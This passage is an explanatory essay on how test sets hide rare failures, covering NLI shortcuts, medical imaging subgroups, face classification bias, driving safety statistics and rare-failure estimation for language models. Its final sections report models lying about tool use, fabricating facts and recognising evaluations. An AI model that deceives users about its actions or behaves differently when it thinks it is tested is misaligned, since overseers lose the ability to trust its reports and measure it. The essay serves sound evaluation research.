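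Natural examples can also be too easy to reveal a failure. In a standard set of film-review sentences, BERT was right on 91.5% of those containing a negation, close to its overall 92.7%, but it failed on 84.8% of CheckList's sentences in which a negation at the end reverses a negative opinion. Grouping the natural test set by whether a sentence contains a negation would have hidden this failure, because the group with negations mixes easy and hard ones.

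The objection is right about error rates. BERT's 4% accuracy on subsequence counterexamples does not mean that its users would see it fail 96% of the time. But the share of counterexamples in MNLI, 0.07%, is not a reliable guide to how often they come up in use either, since it reflects what paid workers chose to write. A program that checks summaries against their source articles, for example, might compare sentences that share many words much more often than MNLI does.

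### What remains of the effect in newer models

BERT still learns the shortcuts when it is fine-tuned on MNLI in the ordinary way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracies of 9.5% on the word-overlap counterexamples, 1.4% on the subsequence ones and 5.3% on the constituent ones. The method with the best overall HANS score raised these to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%. Another method did better on the subsequence counterexamples, at 35.8%, but its accuracy on pairs with the answer "entailment" fell to 72%.

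Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the first in a series of corrections to an MNLI model lowered its HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, and it took six corrections to reach 62.3%. Using a language model to rewrite MNLI pairs was little help in finding counterexamples, since at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites had the form that HANS tests. Larger models can also rely on shortcuts after fine-tuning. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI, and its new training method improved their HANS scores mainly on the counterexamples.

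The evidence on language models without this fine-tuning is older or less direct. *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 failed a small inference test with high word overlap. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that the models of that time often relied on shortcuts, even when the prompt included a few solved examples.

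Stronger models seem to avoid at least one related shortcut, which is to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. The argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 short arguments of this type. Six judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The answers of two small Llama 3.2 models matched believability more often than validity.

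Published HANS scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how well they would do. *Lost in Inference* (2024) states that only one paper introducing a large language model, GPT-3's, had reported results on an inference benchmark. A high score would also be weak evidence, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences and templates may be in the models' training data. New templates with different vocabulary would be a better test.

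Data written by language models still has this problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral recreate part of an older inference data set. They trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, which should not be enough to determine the label. These classifiers were 86% to 96% accurate, so a model that ignored the premise would score highly on a random hold-out from such data.

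## Chest X-rays and faces: subgroups that the labels do not record

The HANS templates separate sentences on which a shortcut works from sentences on which it fails. Medical images are rarely sorted this way. The test set may already contain images on which a shortcut fails, but under the same label as those on which it works.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a data set contains unrecorded subsets that may affect how well a model performs. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, near the centre of the lung or near its edge. If a model missed one of these kinds, computing its accuracy for each label would not reveal it.

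### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images also showed a drain.

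The main measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table shows how often the network was right when it reported a pneumothorax.

| Pneumothorax images | Share | AUC | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
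| All | 100% | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The network ranked an image with a pneumothorax below one without 6% of the time when the patient had a drain and 23% of the time when the patient did not. AUC is popular for rare diseases because it does not depend on how common a condition is, but it does depend on the mix of cases within the condition. If both groups were compared with the same images without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The published 0.87 is lower, so the three AUCs probably do not come from exactly the same comparison.

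Treated patients are easier to classify because a drain is easier to see than the collapsed lung, which may appear only as a faint line. They are also less urgent, because a doctor has already found the problem and a treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, whereas an untreated one can be fatal. For a hospital that wants warnings about unnoticed collapsed lungs, the relevant AUC is 0.77.

These results do not prove that the network looks for drains. Doctors sometimes leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so the network may miss untreated cases because small ones are harder to see. Testing the same images with the drains digitally removed could separate the two explanations, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report no such test. Either way, the overall score overstates how well the network finds untreated cases.

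### Hip fractures and worn joints

A second network detected hip fractures on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of the 643 fractures. However, it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and about 90% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist described as subtle. These percentages imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

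With only 38 subtle fractures, the 90% figure is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 96%.

Rarity does not explain every gap. The labels in MURA, a collection of upper-limb X-rays, give only whether each case is normal or abnormal. A radiologist sorted some of the abnormal cases by what was wrong.

| Abnormal cases | Share of abnormal cases | Correctly labelled "abnormal" | AUC |
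|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hardware, such as screws | 11% | 85% | 0.98 |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 0.76 |

The network's overall AUC was 0.91. It did best on the rarer group, images showing metal, because metal is easy to see. It did worst on joint disease, which was common but subtle and which the original labels missed in 40% of cases.

A larger gap is not necessarily more dangerous. Joint disease has a slightly lower AUC than pneumothorax without a drain, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the joint disease result unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

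### Three ways to find hidden groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups. All three need extra labels only for the test set, which is usually much smaller than the training set.

In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test images with them. The hip and MURA results came from this method. A professional body could agree on a standard list, so that developers report results for the same groups. But the method misses any subclass the expert did not think of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list outdated. Labelling every combination of diagnosis, patient type and image feature may also be impossible in practice.

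Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes, as the search for the Collatz strata did. A radiologist looked through the CXR14 network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. The auditor then needs to label only the groups that look suspicious. However, an auditor can miss a pattern that is hard to see, and a very rare group produces few errors to notice. A dangerous variant that appears twice in a test set can cause at most two missed cases.

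The third method uses a clustering program to sort the images of one class by the values in the network's last internal layer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two to five clusters and looked for a pair with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference. The method found almost nothing on MURA, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

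Clustering can only find groups that the network's internal values separate. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect some separation between groups whose accuracy differs. The network's output depends only on those values, so two groups of the same class with a large gap in accuracy must have different distributions of values.

Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. Their method, GEORGE, splits the clusters further and discards splits that look spurious. On CelebA, a network with an average accuracy of 95.7% scored 56.7% on its worst cluster. This gap reveals a serious problem but understates it, because accuracy on blond men was 40.3%.

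GEORGE also found a group that its researchers had not labelled beforehand. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, 48% of the images of benign lesions contained a coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without those images. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split off a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. On benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, the AUC was 0.875.

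### Gender Shades: a visible attribute that nobody had scored

Skin colour is visible in a photograph, so researchers do not need clustering to find it. But a benchmark still hides differences in accuracy between skin types if it does not record skin type or contains too few people of one type. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that labelled faces as male or female. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks for this task in their documentation.

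Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing collections of faces. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender and age. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

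The table shows error rates from April and May 2017. The last row is a calculated average of each service's four group error rates, weighted by each group's share of IJB-A.

| Group | Share of the new set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
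| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All, new set | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All, in IJB-A's proportions | | 2.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

On a test set with IJB-A's proportions of each group, every service would have been about 95% accurate or better, even though two of them misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. The paper defines its error rate as one minus positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" or "male" outputs that were wrong. But the published totals fit only if the rates are the share of each group misclassified, so two of the paper's labels seem to be swapped.

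Sorting by gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

The European portraits generally had higher resolution, so image quality could have caused some of the differences. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were similar in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The contrast with about 190 darker-skinned men is strong evidence that skin colour alone was not the cause. The evidence that gender alone was not the cause is weaker, because there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

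### Inherent difficulty and small size

Sohoni and colleagues identify two main reasons a model fails on a subgroup. Some subgroups resemble another class so closely that no model can do well on them. Others are learnable, but the model doesn't learn them in training because they contribute little to the average loss.

Their theoretical example of the second cause has two classes, each with a common group and a rare group that makes up a share α of the class. Each case has two measured values, x and y, and the cases in a group lie close to its centre. A straight-line classifier computes a weighted sum of x and y and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero.

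| Group | Centre (x, y) | Correct class | x + y | 4y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | (4, 4) | Positive | 8 | 12 |
| Rare | (−4, 2) | Positive | −2 | 12 |
| Common | (−4, −4) | Negative | −8 | −12 |
| Rare | (4, −2) | Negative | 2 | −12 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, with a limit on the size of the weights. As α approaches zero, only the common groups still affect that average. The rule x + y moves them as far as possible from the dividing line, but it puts both rare groups on the wrong side. Sohoni and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy then falls towards zero at least as fast as α. Natural accuracy meanwhile approaches 100%. The rare groups are not inherently hard, because the rule 4y − x gets all four groups right, and training that minimises the loss of the worst group finds it.

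The skin-lesion results seem to reflect inherent difficulty more. When Sohoni and colleagues trained a network using the true group labels to improve performance on the worst group, the AUC on benign lesions that had needed a biopsy stayed at 0.875. These lesions were not rare, making up 23% of the benign images, and doctors had not been able to classify them by sight either.

### Training for the worst group

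Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for large neural networks, uses the groups in this way. It minimises the highest average loss of any group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weight of a group with a high loss and scales the network's update by that weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Every training example needs a group label, but new inputs do not.

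Group DRO alone did not improve worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. The fully trained network already fitted almost every training example, so no group had much training error left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalised large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. The network then made some training errors, and group DRO affected which groups those errors were in.

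On Waterbirds, the heavier penalty alone cut the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%, while group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%. The table compares the best version of each of three methods, found in a wider search over settings. "Equal sampling" means drawing training examples from every group equally often.

| Data set | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Equal sampling: average | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
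|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 95.1% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.2% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points, which Sagawa and colleagues consider small. On Waterbirds, however, the error rate rose from 3.0% to 6.5%, so someone whose photographs had the same mix of groups as the training set would see more than twice as many errors. Equal sampling was nearly as good on the two image sets, but on MultiNLI it lowered both average and worst-group accuracy, which Sagawa and colleagues think happened because it overemphasised the rare group.

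When nobody has recorded the groups, clusters can stand in for them. Sohoni and colleagues tried this on CelebA.

| Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.7% | 40.3% |
| Clusters from the network's own features | 94.6% | 53.7% |
| Clusters from a pretrained image network's features | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| True groups | 92.8% | 89.3% |

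Most of the difference comes from the quality of the clusters. Blond men made up only 14% of the cluster that best matched them when the clustering used the network's own features, but 93% when it used the pretrained network's features. On the other three data sets, the network's own features worked better, so a developer without any group labels would have trouble knowing which features to use.

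### Subgroup testing of medical AI in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, for companies that want to sell medical devices containing AI. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling explain how well the device performs in important subgroups. It suggests defining these by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, by hospital site, and by the equipment that collects the data. It also recommends a confidence interval for every performance figure. If users can choose between settings, such as alert thresholds, the labelling should give subgroup results for each one.

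These recommendations are not binding, and the guidance was still a draft in July 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is one of the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. An earlier paper, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022), describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval, which is stronger than the draft's wording.

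A company could test every characteristic the draft gives as an example and still miss the chest-drain problem, because treatment is not one of them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI for cancer pathology, proposes a list that includes treatment, as well as tumour grade, stage and type, specimen type and scanner. It calls for studies to routinely report sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, which suggests that many still do not, although it is unclear how many.

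Evidence from breast screening also shows that grouping test cases by patient characteristics is not enough. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) tested networks that classify small regions of mammograms as normal or abnormal. The networks were more likely to miss architectural distortions, in which breast tissue is pulled out of shape, than other abnormalities, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density had a significant association with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms. Such adjustments matter because if one group of patients has more distortions than another, a comparison by patient group alone could show a gap that comes from the type of abnormality.

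Testing combinations of characteristics, as Gender Shades did, can quickly leave too few patients in each group. Suppose a test includes 1,200 people with a disease. Dividing them by two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three levels of severity gives 120 groups with an average of ten people each. If a device detects the disease in nine of the ten people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from about 60% to 98%. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and may need to collect more cases for them.

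Listing subgroups is harder still for devices built on generative AI, which can accept almost any text or image. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, which is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any approach. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, because testing every possible input is impractical. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication. Developers would then confirm that it works under real or clinically representative conditions, using evidence ranging from past patient records to a new clinical study.

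## Driving and deployed language models: from rare-case tests to a failure rate

Subgroup results show where a medical device fails, but a hospital also needs to know how many errors to expect in a month. The expected number of failures also matters for self-driving cars and chatbots, which people use so often that even very rare failures will happen to someone. A stratified test can provide an estimate if each stratum's failure rate is weighted by how often that kind of case occurs in use.

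### From stratum results to one failure rate

Suppose a system fails on a share e_k of the n_k test cases from stratum k, and stratum k makes up a share p_k of the cases in use. The estimated failure rate is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_K e_K.

This is the weighted sum for natural accuracy with errors in place of correct answers. The p_k now have to come from outside the test, because the tester chose the proportions in the test set. The variance of the estimate is

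p₁²e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + … + p_K²e_K(1 − e_K)/n_K,

and its square root is the standard error.

In an invented example, a rare stratum makes up 0.1% of cases. The system fails on 20% of the cases in that stratum and 0.01% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 cases, two of them from the rare stratum. The table compares three ways to allocate 10,000 test cases.

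| Test set | Rare cases | Standard error, rare stratum's error rate | Standard error, overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample | About 10 | 0.13 | 0.00017 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.00014 |
| Best split for the overall rate | 385 | 0.02 | 0.00010 |

The equal split measures the rare stratum's error rate 22 times as precisely as the natural sample, but it hardly improves the overall estimate. The rare stratum has a weight of only 0.001, so an error of 0.13 in its rate shifts the overall estimate by 0.00013. The equal split removes nearly all of that uncertainty. However, the common cases contribute almost as much uncertainty in the natural sample, and the equal split increases their contribution by halving their number.

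A test of 5,000 common cases would have 0.5 failures on average. There is a 61% chance of no failures, which would put the estimated overall failure rate at about 0.02%, and a 30% chance of one, which would put it at about 0.04%. The true rate is 0.03%.

### Choosing how many cases to test in each stratum

Adding one more case to stratum k lowers the variance by about p_k²e_k(1 − e_k)/n_k². If this gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a case to the first improves the estimate. The best split makes the gains equal, so n_k should be proportional to

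p_k × √(e_k(1 − e_k)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, it gives 385 rare cases, 38 times as many as a natural sample but far fewer than an equal split. The formula uses the error rates the test is meant to measure, so a tester first needs a rough estimate of them, perhaps from a small pilot test.

An equal split is better for comparing strata or checking whether a system can handle a rare one. But it can make the overall estimate much less precise when the errors are in a common stratum. Charton's base-1000 network, trained on uniform outcomes, was right on 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1. Such pairs get 61% of the weight in an estimate of its natural accuracy, but the stratified set has only 1,000 of them, so the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. A natural set of the same total size would give a standard error of about 0.15 points.

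Testing more rare cases improves the overall estimate most when the system almost never fails on common ones. If the common stratum in the invented example had an error rate of one in a million, the equal split would cut the overall standard error from 0.00014 to 0.000015.

### What a test with no failures shows

A good system may pass every case in a stratum. The estimated error rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, although the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is r, the chance of passing all n cases is (1 − r)^n. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n cases without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

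In the invented example, a test with no failures among 5,000 common cases would put an upper bound of 0.06% on that stratum's failure rate, which is twice the system's true overall failure rate. Common strata need much larger tests than rare ones to rule out the same number of failures in use. A tester needs 300 rare cases without a failure to show that the rare stratum adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but about 300,000 common cases without a failure to show the same for the common stratum.

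### How many miles a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If self-driving cars drove 275 million miles without a death, that would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

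Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer than people.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to measure a rate or to show an improvement on human drivers.

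| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

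For the second row, a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures to measure a rate to within 20%. At the human rate, observing 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The distances in the third row are also long enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the improvement were 5% instead of 20%, the distance for deaths would be 215 billion miles.

A larger fleet would finish the test sooner, but it would have to drive the same total number of miles. Two thousand cars at the same speed would cover 275 million miles in under eight months and 8.8 billion in 20 years. During that time the developer would probably change the software, so the early miles would be data on a different version. The human benchmark would change too, as it did when the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

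These figures are for random driving, nearly all of which is uneventful. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

### Importance sampling, step by step

In another invented example, a tester wants to know how often a car crashes because another driver runs a red light. A simulator can make dangerous encounters like this one much more common than they are on the road. The crash rate in the simulator is then far too high, but the tester can correct it with importance sampling.

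1. Find the natural probability of the encounter. Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 100,000 of the junctions the car crosses.
2. Choose a higher probability for the simulator, such as one in 10.
3. Run the simulation and count the crashes. In 10,000 crossings, about 1,000 include a driver who runs the light. If the car crashes in 2% of those, there are 20 crashes.
4. Give each crash a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its simulated one. Here that is 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001.
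5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of crossings. The result is 20 × 0.0001/10,000, or one crash in 5 million crossings.

With natural probabilities, a tester would need about 100 million crossings to see 20 such crashes.

If p(x) is the natural probability of a case x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures, divided by the number of cases tested. A case that is 10,000 times more likely in the test than in nature counts for a ten-thousandth as much, which cancels the oversampling and makes the estimate right on average. Stratified testing with reweighting works the same way but gives every case in a stratum the same weight.

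Real encounters are harder to weight because each involves many choices by other drivers, and the encounter's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the ratio were 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight would be about 13,800, and a single crash could dominate the result. A simulator can avoid this by changing probabilities only at dangerous moments and leaving ordinary behaviour at its natural probability, where the ratio is 1.

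Feng and colleagues published a method of this kind in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test, then reweighted the crashes. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the training removes the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keeps the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. Mcity estimates that this reduces the testing needed by about a factor of a thousand. The test would still need 8.8 million simulated miles in place of the 8.8 billion, and its result would be only as good as the simulator's model of traffic.

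### Dangerous cases that the test makes too rare

Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the tester has not thought of an important danger. Suppose that, in the same simulator, a child runs out from between parked cars at one in a million crossings, and the car hits the child half the time. This adds one crash per 2 million crossings, so the true crash rate is 7 in 10 million, more than three times the rate from red lights alone. If the simulator happens to make this encounter ten times rarer than on the road, only one in 2,000 tests of 10,000 crossings each will include such a crash.

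The other 1,999 tests give an estimate of about 2 in 10 million, which is much too low. In the one test that includes the crash, the crash has a weight of 10, and the estimate is more than 1,000 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer runs only one, and that test's estimate will probably look precise because all 20 observed crashes have the same small weight.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 preprint on language models, calls this problem "under-coverage" and points out that it can make an estimate collapse even when the test produces many more failures than natural sampling would.

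Testers usually choose scenarios using a model of how a typical automated car drives. This method becomes less efficient if the car under test behaves differently, according to *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024).

Recent driving research also uses dangerous scenarios without estimating a failure rate. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as an alternative to relying only on total mileage, and notes that learning-based methods can actively search for failures. Engineers can then fix the failures they find. But 50 crashes found this way do not show whether the car is safer than a human driver unless the tester also knows how often each scenario occurs.

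### Making a language model fail more often

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, and a harmful response may appear only once in millions of attempts. Several preprints from 2026 apply importance sampling to these responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a less safe version of a model by changing its internal values while it runs, then samples responses from that version and reweights them to match the original model.

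Suppose the unsafe version writes a particular harmful response with probability 1 in 100, and the original with probability 1 in 10 million. Each time the unsafe version writes it, the response counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. This weight is easier to calculate than that of a traffic encounter, because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text.

The unsafe, amplified version still has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) handles this with two estimates from one batch of responses. In one example, the amplified model failed on 124 of 1,024 attempts. The first estimate reweights those failures, so it can miss any kind that the amplified model rarely produces. The second assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with amplification, and extends that line to the original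 model. Because the estimates rest on different assumptions, a large gap between them is a warning that at least one may be wrong.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which samples only from the original model and so needs no unsafe version. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the failure.

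These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. The failure rate in use also depends on which prompts people send, and that cannot be calculated from the model alone.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave on many more prompts than they had tested. They call the probability that a query produces a harmful response the query's elicitation probability. A developer who tests 1,000 queries once each and sees no failure learns only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Elicitation probabilities give more information because they distinguish a query with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful response from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if both pass the test.

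The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. For example, suppose 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, so the line implies that each further tenfold increase in rarity reduces it by a sixth of its current value.

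| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest value of this probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

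Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

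Low-risk queries can also add up to a large total risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method needs no strata, but it assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. The researchers did not study what happens when users change their behaviour or when attackers adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but did not test this because measuring the true answer would be too expensive.

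### The case for natural traffic

The strongest argument for natural sampling comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users type. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the company's models on past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

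The table shows five of their forecasts for GPT-5.4. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
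| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, although GPT-5.4 was already in use by then. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. For other kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were often close enough to show whether the new model would be better or worse.

OpenAI's usual tests for harmful content use difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. In 13 cases, the failure rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next. Natural conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, failures involving violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in use but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult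 prompts. A developer who relied on the difficult prompts would have thought the new model was worse.

GPT-5.2 also rarely recognized simulated conversations as tests. When researchers asked it whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for about 5% of both simulated and real conversations, but for at least 98.9% of cases in every group of conventional tests. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

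If a model has a different error rate when it recognises a test, reweighted estimates can be wrong as well as ordinary test scores. Weights correct only the proportions of common and rare cases, so the weighted sum is right only if the test cases in each stratum resemble the real ones.

The evidence for natural sampling has limits. Overall, simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior about as well as assuming they would match GPT-5.2's, because many rates barely changed. Simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Most of its largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked.

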